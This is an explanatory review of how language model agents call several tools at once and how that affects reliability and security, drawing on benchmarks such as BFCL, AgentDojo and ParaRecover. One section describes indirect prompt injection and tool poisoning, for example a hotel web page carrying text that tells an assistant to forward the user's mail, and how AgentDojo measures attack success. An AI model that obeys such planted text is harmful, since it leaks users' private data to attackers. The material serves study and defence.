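# How using several tools at once affects the security and reliability of language model agents

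## How an agent calls several tools and how failures are counted

A language model agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that it can call tools, read their results and act again. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a mailbox search or a payment. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the function and supplies its arguments. The application around the model then runs the function and returns the output as text. Early research mainly studied whether a model could pick one suitable tool and write one valid call. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the focus has since moved to coordinating many tools over long tasks.

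An agent may now have dozens of tools installed, call several at once and read all their results in a single context, which is the text the model reads at each step. That context can include both private mail and a web page written by a stranger. Combining tools in this way affects how often the agent gets a task right, how easily an outsider can redirect it, and how much confidential information it leaks.

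### The agent loop

Consider an assistant with access to a user's accounts. The user mentions a workshop in Lisbon in the second week of March, gives a link to a hotel, and asks the assistant to arrange the trip and email the plan to a colleague, Priya.

Before the model writes anything, the application assembles the context from its own standing instructions, the user's request and a description of each available tool. Each description contains the tool's name, a sentence or two on what it does, and a schema listing the arguments it accepts. The model then writes three calls in one turn, to search the mailbox for the invitation, read the calendar for that week and fetch the hotel's page. In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes for Claude models, each call has an identifier, which the application also attaches to the result so that the model can match the two.

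The application runs the three functions, adds the calls and their results to the context, and runs the model again. The invitation gives the venue and Priya's address. The calendar shows a week of appointments, including one with a doctor. The hotel's page has room prices and whatever else its owner put there. The model then writes a fourth call, to send an email. The application sends the email and returns a confirmation. On its third run, the model writes a closing message to the user instead of another call, which ends the loop. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle, which an application can repeat for as many calls as a task requires.

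Xu and colleagues describe the loop formally. At step t, the model has a history hₜ, which contains the request and every earlier action with its feedback. It chooses an action aₜ, which is either a tool call (dₜ, uₜ) or a Finish action with the final answer. In a tool call, dₜ is a tool from the installed inventory and uₜ is its arguments. Running the call returns feedback fₜ and may change the state of the outside world from sₜ to sₜ₊₁. The application appends the action and its feedback to the history, and the next action can depend on the whole history. So the doctor's appointment and every line of the hotel's page can influence the email, although the task needed only the dates, the prices and an address.

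### Four meanings of "several tools"

The phrase covers four quantities, which the trip example keeps small enough to count.

| Quantity | Value in the trip example |
|---|---|
| Tools installed (the tool pool) | Perhaps 40, of which the task uses 4 |
| Calls written in one turn | 3 in the first turn, 1 in the second |
| Results sharing one context | 3 at the moment the model writes the email |
| Calls in the longest chain | 2, since the email depends on what the reads returned |

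Developers can change the number of available tools, the amount of text in the context, the number of parallel calls and the length of call chains almost independently, so evidence about one may not apply to another. With the search feature in Anthropic's *Advanced tool use*, a model looks up tools when it needs them, so the tool pool can grow into the thousands without the descriptions filling the context. An agent that makes one call per turn for thirty turns makes no parallel calls but ends with thirty results in its context. An agent that makes thirty independent reads in a single turn also ends with thirty results, but its longest chain of dependent calls is one call.

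Tool pools often mix tools from different suppliers, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, makes this easy. Programs called servers offer the tools, and the user's application, the host, runs a separate client for each server. The client requests the server's list of tools and later passes on the model's calls. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. Under its current specification, the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), tool names need only be unique within one server. Two servers may therefore both offer a tool named "search", and the host has to distinguish them, for instance by adding a prefix. The specification also requires clients to treat a server's annotations about how its tools behave as untrusted unless they trust the server.

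Under the design principles of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into another server. The host, however, gathers context from all the servers for the model, so the separation does not extend to the model's context. In the trip example, the web server cannot read the mailbox, but the model reads both the mailbox results and the web page, and it can copy text from either into its next call.

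The July 2026 version also removed sessions from the protocol. A server that needs to keep data between calls, such as a half-finished booking, returns an identifier that the model has to copy into each later call. A copying error alone can then make a chain of calls fail.

### Parallel, sequential and programmatic calls

Parallel calls are calls that the model writes in one turn, before it has seen any of their results. Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* lets the application run them all at once or in order, as long as it returns all the results together in the next message. Either way, the model chooses every argument without knowing what the other calls will return. In the trip example, the three reads can be parallel because the user supplied the week and the link, but the email has to wait until the model has read the invitation, which contains Priya's address. Claude models since Claude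 4 make parallel calls by default when a request benefits from several tools.

*W&D* (Lin, Liew and colleagues, 2026) defines a sequential trace as a series of triples (Rₜ, Aₜ, Oₜ), each containing some reasoning, one call and one observation. In a parallel trace, each piece of reasoning is instead paired with a set of m calls and a set of m observations. Parallel calling saves time and money. On 100 questions from BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 and making three calls per turn reached 68% accuracy at a total cost of $65.70, taking an average of 904 seconds per question. With one call per turn, it reached 66% at a total cost of $102.50, taking an average of 1,523 seconds per question. The two-point difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the saving of more than a third in cost is unlikely to be.

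Sequential calls are slower, but they let the model use the result of one call to choose the next. If the calendar shows that the user is away until Wednesday, the model can then check the hotel's site for the right nights. With parallel calls, it would have checked the wrong nights before seeing the calendar.

In programmatic tool calling, the model writes a program that makes the calls. According to Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, the model writes Python code that runs in an isolated container. When the code reaches a tool function, it pauses while the application runs the tool and returns the result to the code, not to the model. Only the program's final output enters the model's context. For example, to find the three cheapest of twenty hotels, a program could make twenty calls to fetch the hotels' pages, extract the prices and print three lines. Only those three lines would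 enter the context.

How much programmatic calling saves depends on the task. In Anthropic's internal tests, it cut billed input tokens (the units of text that the model reads) by about 38% on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, without changing accuracy. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which each turn needs only one or two calls in sequence, it raised costs by about 8% and did not change scores. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, which uses JavaScript, recommends direct calls when each result should shape the model's next decision. It also recommends them by default for actions that write data or need approval, so that the point of authorisation stays clear.

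Programmatic calling also limits what can influence the model to the text that the program prints. A tool result may contain code, and Anthropic warns developers that running it can be dangerous.

### Indirect prompt injection and the measures

Indirect prompt injection is an attack that puts instructions in content the agent will read through a tool. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) introduced the attack and demonstrated it on working products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. In the trip example, someone who controls the hotel's page could add text telling the assistant to forward the user's mail. The attacker does not need access to the user's accounts, because the agent already has it. According to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the underlying problem is that current models do not enforce a boundary between the instructions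 and the data in a prompt, which both arrive as text.

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, distinguish this from related attacks. In direct prompt injection, the attacker controls part of the user's own input. In tool poisoning, a tool's name or description contains malicious instructions, or its code is harmful. An attacker can also plant false data that contains no instructions, such as a wrong account number for the hotel's deposit, and the agent may go wrong while doing exactly what the user asked.

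Kim and colleagues also divide tools into those that retrieve information and those that change something. The related terms "source" and "sink" are more useful for tracing data. A source is a tool that brings data in, and a sink is a tool that sends data out or changes something. One tool can be both, as when fetching a web page brings text in but the requested address carries text out to whoever runs the site.

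Research on these risks often uses two rates. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. The leakage rate is the share of tasks in which the agent discloses information that the task did not require, whether or not there is an attacker. If the email to Priya explains that Thursday is impossible because of a doctor's appointment, the agent has leaked information, even though it planned the trip well.

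### What AgentDojo tests

Much of the evidence on injection comes from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has four simulated environments, with 74 tools in total: an office workspace with email, calendar and files; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. The first version contained 97 user tasks, some needing as many as 18 chained calls, and 27 injection tasks, each an attacker's goal. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same environment gives 629 security cases.

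Each environment has marked places where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email, and the attack text is inserted there within realistic content. After the run, fixed code inspects the final state to see, for example, whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an attack that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that the benchmark also gives the agent each injection task as an ordinary request, to confirm that it can do the task. Without this check, an agent that was unable to do the task could appear secure.

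AgentDojo reports three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves with no attack present. The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met. AgentDojo defines utility under attack as the share of security cases in which the agent solves the user's task with no adversarial side effects. Later papers sometimes drop the condition about side effects. *SecOPD* (2026), which tests a defence, counts success on the user's task whether or not the attack also worked, so the same run can count towards both utility under attack and the attack success rate.

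The benchmark has also grown. *SecOPD* used version 1.2.1, which has 949 pairs. The whole increase is in the workspace environment, which went from 240 pairs to 560. Office tasks now count for much more in an average over all pairs, so figures from the two versions are not directly comparable.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises AgentDojo and four similar benchmarks for relying on direct tasks and on template attacks not tailored to the task. A low attack success rate under these conditions is weak evidence that an agent is safe against a determined attacker. AgentDojo can also insert the attack text in more than one marked place in a single test case, so its success rate measures how often attacks succeed per case, not how often an agent obeys a single poisoned result.

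### Three baselines

A first estimate of how risk grows with the number of tools treats each call as independent. If a task needs n calls to all be right, and each is right with probability p, the chance of success is pⁿ. With p = 0.95 and n = 8 this is about 0.66, so an agent that gets 95% of single calls right would fail about a third of its eight-call tasks. The estimate also assumes that p is the same for every call and does not change with n, and that no error gets repaired.

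Now suppose the context holds n poisoned results and the agent obeys each with probability q, again independently. The chance that it obeys at least one is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which is about 0.18 for q = 0.02 and n = 10. Only poisoned results count toward n, so if just one of ten results is poisoned, the chance stays at 0.02 unless the other nine change how the model treats the poisoned one.

The remaining baseline counts the possible flows of data from a source to a sink. An agent with s sources and k sinks has s × k of them. The trip example has three sources and one sink, so it has three flows. If the assistant can also write to the calendar and submit a booking form, there are nine. The count assumes that data from any source can reach any sink, which is roughly true when all the results share a context. It doesn't measure how likely a flow is or whether it does harm. Some flows are intended,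 such as the hotel's prices reaching Priya. The count also treats each source separately, although an email can combine facts from several. With three sources, a single sink could receive data from any of seven non-empty combinations.

### Why real errors need not be independent

The first two baselines multiply probabilities, which assumes the calls fail independently. This is the step most likely to mislead. If the model misreads "the second week of March", it will search the mail, the calendar and the hotel's site for the same wrong dates, and the calls will fail together. Suppose eight calls are each right 95% of the time. If all their errors coincide, the agent gets everything right 95% of the time, while multiplying gives 66%. If no two errors ever occur in the same task, the figure is 1 − 8 × 0.05 = 0.60, or 60%. Any pattern of dependence gives a figure from 60% to 95%, so the independent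 estimate is near the bottom of the range.

Uneven difficulty has a similar effect. If calls are always right on half of the tasks and right 90% of the time on the other half, the average accuracy per call is still 0.95, but the share of tasks with eight correct calls rises to about 0.72.

The same reasoning applies to attacks. If a model has a q = 0.02 chance of obeying any one poisoned result, its chance of obeying at least one of ten lies between 0.02 and 0.20. If the ten results carry copies of one text that the model reliably ignores, the extra copies add little to that chance. Different attacks add more because they are closer to independent attempts.

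The calls in a chain affect one another directly. Xu and colleagues note that in a strictly linear sequence, early mistakes accumulate through the later steps. For example, a wrong date in the first result makes a correct booking nearly impossible. But a chain also gives the agent a chance to correct errors. The MCP specification recommends that clients show the model the error messages from failed calls, so that it can adjust the arguments and try again. An agent that recovers from most of its errors can have a success rate far above pⁿ.

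Extra calls can help an agent catch errors. Lin and colleagues describe a question about tuition fees at Virginia Tech, a US university, where the page-reading tool failed to load a document and made up an answer. The agent that made one call accepted it, while the agent that made several overlapping calls received made-up answers that disagreed, judged the tool unreliable, searched again and found the right figure. Not every call had to be right for this to work, but if the tool had repeated the same false figure, the agent would have had no such warning.

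All of these ranges are calculated with fixed p and q. If a longer context makes each call less accurate, or if one poisoned result makes the next more persuasive, then p falls or q rises as n grows, and the true failure rate can exceed the worst case above. Finding out whether this happens requires experiments that vary the number of calls or results and keep the rest of the task the same.

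## Writing several correct calls in one turn

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public benchmark, groups requests by how many calls a correct answer needs, so its scores show whether a model that writes one call well can also write several at once.

### How the leaderboard groups and scores requests

*Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) defines the groups by the number of functions available and the number of calls the model must write. No call in these groups depends on another's output, so a model can write all the calls in one turn.

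| Category | Functions offered | Calls required | A version from the trip example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | One | One | Read the calendar for one week |
| Multiple | Several | One | Read the calendar, with mailbox and web tools also on offer |
| Parallel | One | Two or more | Read the calendar for two separate weeks |
| Parallel multiple | Several | Two or more | Read the calendar and fetch the hotel's page |

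The name "multiple" refers to the functions on offer, so a high score in that category shows that a model can choose between functions but isn't evidence that it can write several calls. The leaderboard also has "irrelevance" requests, where none of the functions fits and the model should call none. Its "live" categories use requests from real users, while experts wrote the requests in the original categories.

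A program scores each answer by comparing the model's calls with a reference list, without running the functions. According to a grading prompt in *UniACE* (2026) that restates the leaderboard's rules, the number of calls and the function names must match the list, but the calls can be in any order. *Live API-Bench* (2025), which reuses the leaderboard's error-analysis script, lists other errors, such as leaving out a required argument, adding one that the function does not accept, or giving a wrong value.

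Any one of these errors fails the whole request, so a model that writes seven of eight calls correctly scores the same as one that writes none correctly. The score on a request with n calls therefore corresponds to pⁿ in the first baseline, the chance that every call is correct.

### Single and parallel scores in the same model

Some models are better than others at everything, so the useful comparison is between each model's own single-call and parallel scores. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) gives both scores for nine open models, including Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss institutions ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS. The table shows eight of them, with scores as percentages, and the number at the end of each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The last column is the square of the simple (single-call) score, which is what the independent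 baseline predicts for two calls.

| Model | Simple | Multiple | Parallel | Parallel multiple | Simple score squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 91.8 | 91.5 | 24.0 | 9.5 | 84.3 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 78.8 | 79.0 | 64.0 | 55.5 | 62.1 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 93.3 | 92.0 | 87.5 | 82.0 | 87.0 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 85.3 | 86.0 | 81.5 | 74.0 | 72.8 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 79.8 | 83.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 63.7 |
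| Qwen3.5 9B | 87.0 | 93.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 75.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.3 | 93.5 | 89.0 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.3 | 94.5 | 88.5 | 89.5 | 88.9 |

A parallel request needs at least two calls, so the last column is the highest score the baseline allows. In the parallel category, six of the eight models beat that score or come within half a point of it. The comparison is rough because the categories contain different requests, whose individual calls may not be equally hard. Still, these six models show no sign that writing a second call makes the first one worse.

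Apertus 1.0 70B and EuroLLM 9B behave quite differently. Apertus 1.0 70B gets 92% of single calls right but scores only 24% on parallel requests. If its errors were independent, a score that low would mean it got only 49% of its calls right. It seems to lack a separate skill for writing several calls at once, which further training can supply. Between versions 1.0 and 1.5, the 70B model's simple score rose by 1.5 points and its parallel score by 63.5. The smaller model's parallel score fell from 80.0% to 64.0%, and Xu, Turki and colleagues list its weakness on these requests as a known limitation.

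The same models score between 0% and 81.3% on live parallel requests. These scores deserve little weight because they are all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the test had only 16 requests.

In *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, Halloran (2026) found a similar collapse in a model with 3 billion parameters. After repairing several bugs that stopped the model from running properly, Halloran gave it 30 requests from each category. It got 19 right in the simple category, 13 in multiple, 1 in parallel and 9 in parallel multiple. If errors were independent, a model that gets 19 of 30 single calls right would get about 12 of 30 pairs right. Halloran calls the model "near-perfect" at single calls in the abstract, but 19 of 30 is 63%.

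### Which errors make the calls fail

In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B on equally large sets of synthetic examples. One set was their own, and the other two came from the earlier projects APIGen and ToolACE. They sorted the models' errors on 200 parallel multiple requests.

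| Training data | All calls correct | Wrong number of calls | Right number, but a wrong name or value | Unreadable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenstein and colleagues' own | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| APIGen | 83.5% | 5.5% | 10% | 1% |
| ToolACE | 55% | 36% | 7% | 2% |

Nearly all of the difference between the three models comes from how often they wrote the wrong number of calls, usually too few. Among readable answers with the right number of calls, about 11% failed in each model. The ToolACE model appears to make the fewest mistakes with names and values only because so many of its answers had already failed for having the wrong number of calls. The training data therefore affected whether a model wrote every call it needed, but had little effect on how accurately it filled in the names and values.

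The same caution applies to other error counts from the leaderboard. The script that *Live API-Bench* describes checks the number of calls before it checks names and values, and it records only the first error it finds. If an answer has a missing call and also a wrong date, the script would not record the wrong date.

In Halloran's test, the model failed only by writing the wrong number of calls. On the parallel requests, it almost always wrote one call when it needed two. It got all 30 irrelevance requests right, so it could recognise when to make no call.

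A single-call test cannot show whether a model stops making calls too early. The ToolACE model scored 78.3% on simple requests and 77.5% on several calls to one function, but 55% on calls to different functions, which would be hard to predict from either of the other scores. The APIGen model did better on parallel multiple requests (83.5%) than on simple ones (61.5%).

Unreadable output was rare in Greenstein and colleagues' test, but small changes in formatting can make it common. Nanbeige's prompt template contains a default instruction about using tools, but dropped it if an application supplied any instructions of its own. The model then produced malformed text when it attempted several calls. Halloran found that restoring the same text by hand did not help, because the template then added two line breaks after it. In that case the fault lay in the text around the request, and a developer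 who tested only single calls might never notice it.

The test set-up can matter more than the number of calls. In Greenstein and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B without the extra training also scored 50% on simple requests and 34.5% on parallel multiple ones. In the Apertus report, what appears to be the same model scored 94.3% and 88.5%. This is likely because of how each group passed the functions to the model and read its answers. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes two options in the leaderboard's software. One uses the interface's dedicated tool-calling fields, and the other pastes the function descriptions into the prompt and extracts the calls from plain text. Scores from different groups are therefore a poor basis for comparing models, and the drop from single to parallel calls is meaningful only within one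 set-up.

### Frontier models and longer lists of calls

The results so far come from open models with at most 70 billion parameters, most of them far smaller. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between November 2024 and July 2026. The newest include Claude Sonnet 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. The models answered 309 requests from the leaderboard's fourth version, first with ordinary calls in JSON, a standard text format for structured data, and then with programs.

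With ordinary calls, the 14 models averaged 86.1% on simple requests and 85.5% on parallel ones. If each call succeeded independently at the simple rate, two calls would both be correct only 74% of the time. The paper lists identical averages for parallel and parallel multiple requests, so it probably pooled the two. On live requests, the average fell from 76.6% for single calls to 66.1% for parallel ones, though each category had only about 25 requests. These models show no obvious weakness in making two or three parallel calls, except perhaps when real users word the request.

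Differences between the models' scores on this test also need careful interpretation. With ordinary calls, GPT-4o from 2024 scored 81.9% overall and GPT-5.6-Sol from 2026 scored 72.2%, but the older model is unlikely to be better at using tools. Some of the remaining errors may come from mistakes in the answer key, which Patel and colleagues acknowledge are possible.

Patel and colleagues also tested much longer lists, with 32 tasks that each needed 7 to 48 independent calls. In one task, the model was given the names of seven invented countries and had to find the three with the largest populations, which requires a lookup for each country. The main score was the share of tasks in which the model issued every call.

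With ordinary calls, ten of the 14 models completed all 32 tasks. A model with an independent 98% chance of getting each call right would complete only 38% of tasks with 48 calls. Long lists of similar calls are probably easier than this calculation implies because the calls share a pattern. Once a model has the function and argument right for the first country, it only has to change the country's name.

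GPT-5 was the clearest exception, completing 23 of the 32 tasks (71.9%). Its accuracy fell once a task needed more than 13 calls, as it began to leave calls out. Claude Sonnet 5 completed all 32, so Patel and colleagues gave it longer lists to find its limit:

| Calls required | Claude Sonnet 5, measured | Independent baseline, fitted to 72 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 100% | 76% |
| 72 | 75% | 75% |
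| 100 | 0% | 67% |

Under the baseline, a score of 75% at 72 calls implies an accuracy of about 99.6% per call, and success should decline gradually as the list grows. Instead, the model went from complete success to complete failure within 30 extra calls. Patel and colleagues suspect that the cause is how Anthropic's models write out parallel calls, since GPT-5.6-Sol still issued every call on a list of 100. A cap on response length would produce the same pattern. In either case, a developer could test an agent on lists of 50 calls, see no errors, and still have it fail on every list of 100.

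### Writing a program instead

In the programmatic version of the test, the model wrote one Python script that made all the calls. A script can loop over a list of names, so the model does not have to write out each call. On the 32 tasks with 7 to 48 calls, this method did as well as ordinary calls or better for 13 of the 14 models. But ten of those 13 were ties at 100%, which leaves three models that improved:

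| Model | Ordinary calls | Programmatic calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23 of 32 (71.9%) | 31 of 32 (96.9%) |
| GPT-5-nano | 25 of 32 (78.1%) | 28 of 32 (87.5%) |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 31 of 32 (96.9%) | 32 of 32 (100%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 31 of 32 (96.9%) | 29 of 32 (90.6%) |

Only GPT-5's gain is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Claude Sonnet 5 also had no limit with programs and issued every call at both 72 and 100. So the method mainly helps when a list is long enough to make a model drop calls, and that length varies greatly between models.

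Programmatic calling also saves tokens on long lists. It adds a fixed number of tokens to the prompt, which has to contain the Python functions and instructions for using them, so below about 26 calls it used more tokens than ordinary calling. At 30 calls the two were close, with 3,559 tokens for ordinary calls and 3,380 for a program. At 48 calls, ordinary calls used 5,097 tokens and a program used 3,535.

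On the leaderboard's own parallel requests, which need far fewer calls, programs scored 71.4% on average, compared with 85.5% for ordinary calls. Much of the gap came from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini. In scripts with more than one line, these models often wrote a backslash and the letter n instead of a line break. Python then rejected the whole script, so every call in it failed. With ordinary calls, a formatting mistake in one call need not affect the others, although the leaderboard would mark the request as failed either way.

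Over all 309 requests, 11 of the 14 models did at least as well with programs, but the average was slightly lower (77.0% compared with 78.6%) because the other three models lost between 20 and 27 points each. The 11 include all five Anthropic models and all three GPT-5.6 versions, so the method looks safer for recent models, although GPT-5.4-mini, one of the three that did worse, dates from March 2026.

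In all of these tests, the functions were stubs that returned the arguments they were given and contacted no outside service. The scores therefore measure whether a model requested the right calls, but not how it handles slow services, error messages or unexpected results.

The stubs matter most in a further test of 52 tasks with chains of 2 to 20 calls. In one task, the model had to find the circumference of a circle with radius 7 and then use the answer as the side of a square. An agent with a working tool would call the circumference function and pass its output to the next call. Here the stub returned only the radius, so the model's script calculated the circumference itself and inserted the result in the next call. The task therefore tested whether the model knew the formula and could write two well-formed calls, but not whether it could pass a value from one tool to another.

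Most useful chains depend on facts that a model cannot work out, such as Priya's address in the trip example. A program that guessed the address would be worse than no program. The chaining test was also inconclusive, since six models did better with programs, seven did worse and one did equally well. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 80.8% to 96.2%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 88.5% to 73.1%.

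### Whether extra calls improve the answer

A model gains nothing from correct parallel calls if the extra results do not help with the task. Lin and colleagues' research agent provides a test of this, since they varied both the calls per turn and the maximum number of turns. Before each turn, they told the model how many calls to make if it needed any. The table gives GPT-5's accuracy on the same 100 BrowseComp questions.

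| Calls per turn | At most 10 turns | At most 25 turns | At most 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 55% | 66% |
| 3 | 48% | 68% | 68% |
| 5 | 53% | 65% | 60% |
| 8 | 56% | 67% | 63% |

Extra calls help most when turns are scarce. With a limit of 10 turns, going from one call per turn to eight raised accuracy by 12 points. With a limit of 100 turns, three calls per turn did about as well as one, and five or eight did slightly worse. Because the test had only 100 questions, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

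An agent that makes more calls per turn also makes more calls in total, so part of the gain may come from more searching. Three of the settings used a similar total of roughly 40 to 50 calls per question. The agent scored 66% with one call per turn over an average of 46 turns, 68% with three per turn over 16 turns, and 53% with five per turn over 9 turns. Moderate grouping did not lower the score, but the agent did much worse when it had few chances to read results and change direction.

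Lin and colleagues also tried changing the number of calls per turn during a task. Starting with three, then dropping to two and later to one, scored 6 points higher than making three calls every turn. Starting with one and increasing the number gave the worst result of the schedules they compared. This fits the idea that a broad search is most useful early, before the agent knows which leads are promising.

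Individual runs suggest several reasons why parallel calls can improve an answer. One question was about football matches between 1990 and 1994, with conditions on the referee, yellow cards and substitutions. The agent limited to one call per turn put nearly all the conditions into a single search and found little. The agent with parallel calls searched separately for the referees at the 1990 and 1994 World Cups and found the data it needed. In another case, parallel searches led the agent to an official United Nations yearbook, while the single-call agent relied on a database with a different figure. These examples were hand-picked, so they show how parallel calls can help but not how often they do.

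The benefit was much smaller for the two open models in the study. With three calls per turn, Qwen3-235B rose from 8% to 11% and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 38% to 39%, and both changes could be due to chance. DeepSeek's average number of turns fell from 78 to 53, but Qwen's rose from 19 to 52, so being able to issue parallel calls does not guarantee that a model will use the results efficiently.

*E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks that require them to change data as well as find information, whereas research questions only require finding information. Its 323 tasks take place in simulated versions of three Tencent products: a game, a music service and a meeting application. A program compares the final database with the expected one, so an agent can group its calls in any way that produces the right outcome.

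In 197 of the tasks, the agent has to collect a complete set of records before it acts. For example, a user might ask it to add every unavailable song among their favourites to a playlist. Parallel calls can fetch those records in fewer turns, but one missing call can leave out a song and fail the task, much as it would on the leaderboard. Kimi-K3, the best of 11 models, succeeded in 73.8% of attempts, with three attempts at each task. Even the strongest models solved fewer than 60% of the tasks on all three attempts. When Zheng and colleagues let the agents run code, accuracy improved, but the share of tasks solved on all three attempts stayed below 70%. These scores do not measure parallel calling alone, because 207 of the tasks also contain calls that depend on earlier results.

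## Ordering calls, and actions that interfere or fail

An agent can safely write several calls in one turn only if none of them needs another to finish first. In the trip example, the email has to wait for the search that finds Priya's address. Order matters even more for calls that change something, because an early email or a duplicate booking affects people outside the conversation.

### When one call has to wait for another

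*ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats one call as dependent on another if it needs an output or a change of state that the other produces. It trains models to write plans as directed acyclic graphs. Each node is a call, each arrow runs from a call to one that depends on it, and no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. The application runs all the calls with no incoming arrows at the same time, removes them from the graph, and repeats this until no calls are left.

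Suppose the user in the trip example also asks the assistant to book a room. The graph then has five calls:

| Call | Has to wait for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox | Nothing | The user named the workshop |
| Read the calendar | Nothing | The user named the week |
| Fetch the hotel's page | Nothing | The user supplied the link |
| Book a room | The calendar and the hotel's page | It needs the free nights and the price |
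| Email Priya | The mailbox search and the booking | It needs Priya's address, and the room has to exist before the email announces it |

The application can run the three reads together, then the booking, then the email. The task then takes the time of the slowest read plus the time of the booking and the email.

The email call needs an address from the mailbox search, so if the model does not have the address, an argument is obviously missing. The email also depends on the room having been booked, but it need not include anything that the booking returned. A model can therefore write a complete, valid email call saying that the room is booked before the booking is made, and a check of the arguments would not catch the mistake.

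Some orderings are useful but not essential. The hotel's page is more informative once the agent has checked the calendar for the nights the user needs, but the agent can fetch the page first. Yue and colleagues mapped the links between 50,011 real tool interfaces and used language models to classify each link as strong or conditional. Of the 147,503 links, 43,087 (29%) were strong. An application that waited for every conditional link would therefore lose much of the benefit of parallel calls.

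### Using values that are not yet known

Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, tested whether models can work out the order of calls. Each task gave the model some starting values, a list of functions and a target value to find. The functions had meaningless names, so the model had to use labels on their inputs and outputs to infer the hidden graph connecting them. A function returned the right number only if all its inputs were right. Otherwise it returned a random wrong number without an error message, so one mistake could carry through the rest of the task.

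GPT-5 did best of the seven models, all from 2025. It solved 72.5% of tasks that needed 5 functions, 38.2% of those that needed 10, and 15.0% of those that needed 20. If each call had succeeded independently at the rate implied by the 5-function tasks, GPT-5 would have solved 53% of the 10-function tasks and 28% of the 20-function tasks. Its accuracy per call therefore fell as the tasks grew, unlike that of most models in the tests of short parallel lists.

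Graph depth probably explains part of the fall, since longer tasks also had longer chains. Among tasks with 10 required functions, GPT-5 solved close to 90% when the other functions all fed directly into the last one, but fewer than 30% when the longest chain had four to eight links.

A program sorted the faulty calls by cause. In every model, the most common error was using a value the model did not yet have, which made up 66.8% to 81.3% of errors. Most of the rest used a wrong value in place of one the model had already obtained. Calls to nonexistent functions never exceeded 2.4%, so a check of names and formats would have missed nearly all of the faulty calls.

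These percentages are based on calls rather than tasks, so a model that keeps going after a mistake contributes more errors. The highest figure, 81.3%, is for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which made only 235 errors because it usually gave up after one or two calls. GPT-5's figure of 79.6% comes from 6,054 errors, so it is more reliable.

A model makes this error if it writes a dependent call too early or skips a required call. In one run, GPT-5 never called two of the required functions and twice called the final function with unrelated numbers. In another, it obtained the right value but then passed a different function's output to the next call.

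Maekawa and colleagues found a simple partial remedy, which was to change the functions so that each result also listed every value the model had obtained so far. On tasks with five required functions, this raised GPT-5's success rate from 62.5% to 81.3%. The list contained no new information, so some of the failures must have come from losing track of earlier results. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 gained little or did slightly worse.

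Programmatic calling is another way to keep track, because a script can store each result in a variable and pass it to the next function. Python stops with an error if the script uses a variable before giving it a value. This check doesn't help if the model writes a guessed value directly into the script.

### Finding and repairing errors in a parallel plan

An agent may recover from a mistake, but in a parallel plan it has to work out which later calls the mistake affected. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) presents a benchmark for this, with 10,626 cases and 14 types of error. Four types concern the plan's structure, such as a missing dependency or running independent calls one by one. Four concern arguments, and six concern tools, including timeouts, missing calls and redundant calls.

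Some of the errors came from real agent runs, and Guan and colleagues inserted others into correct runs. In the easier cases, the error occurred in the latest round, while in the harder ones it had already spread to later rounds or several errors had accumulated. The model received the previous graph and the latest tool results, explained what had gone wrong and wrote a new graph. It was scored on the graph's structure, the diagnosis and the replanning, with five marks for each.

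The table gives results on the harder cases for six of the models. The first three scores are out of 100, and the last column is the share of tasks completed when the agent continued with the new plan.

| Model | Structure | Diagnosis | Replanning | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.4 | 76.4 | 53.8 | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.5 | 71.1 | 57.0 | 93.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.2 | 62.1 | 47.2 | 93.2% |
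| GPT-5.2 | 55.2 | 80.8 | 41.6 | 91.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.4 | 51.1 | 26.7 | 91.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 44.9 | 40.4 | 25.5 | 88.8% |

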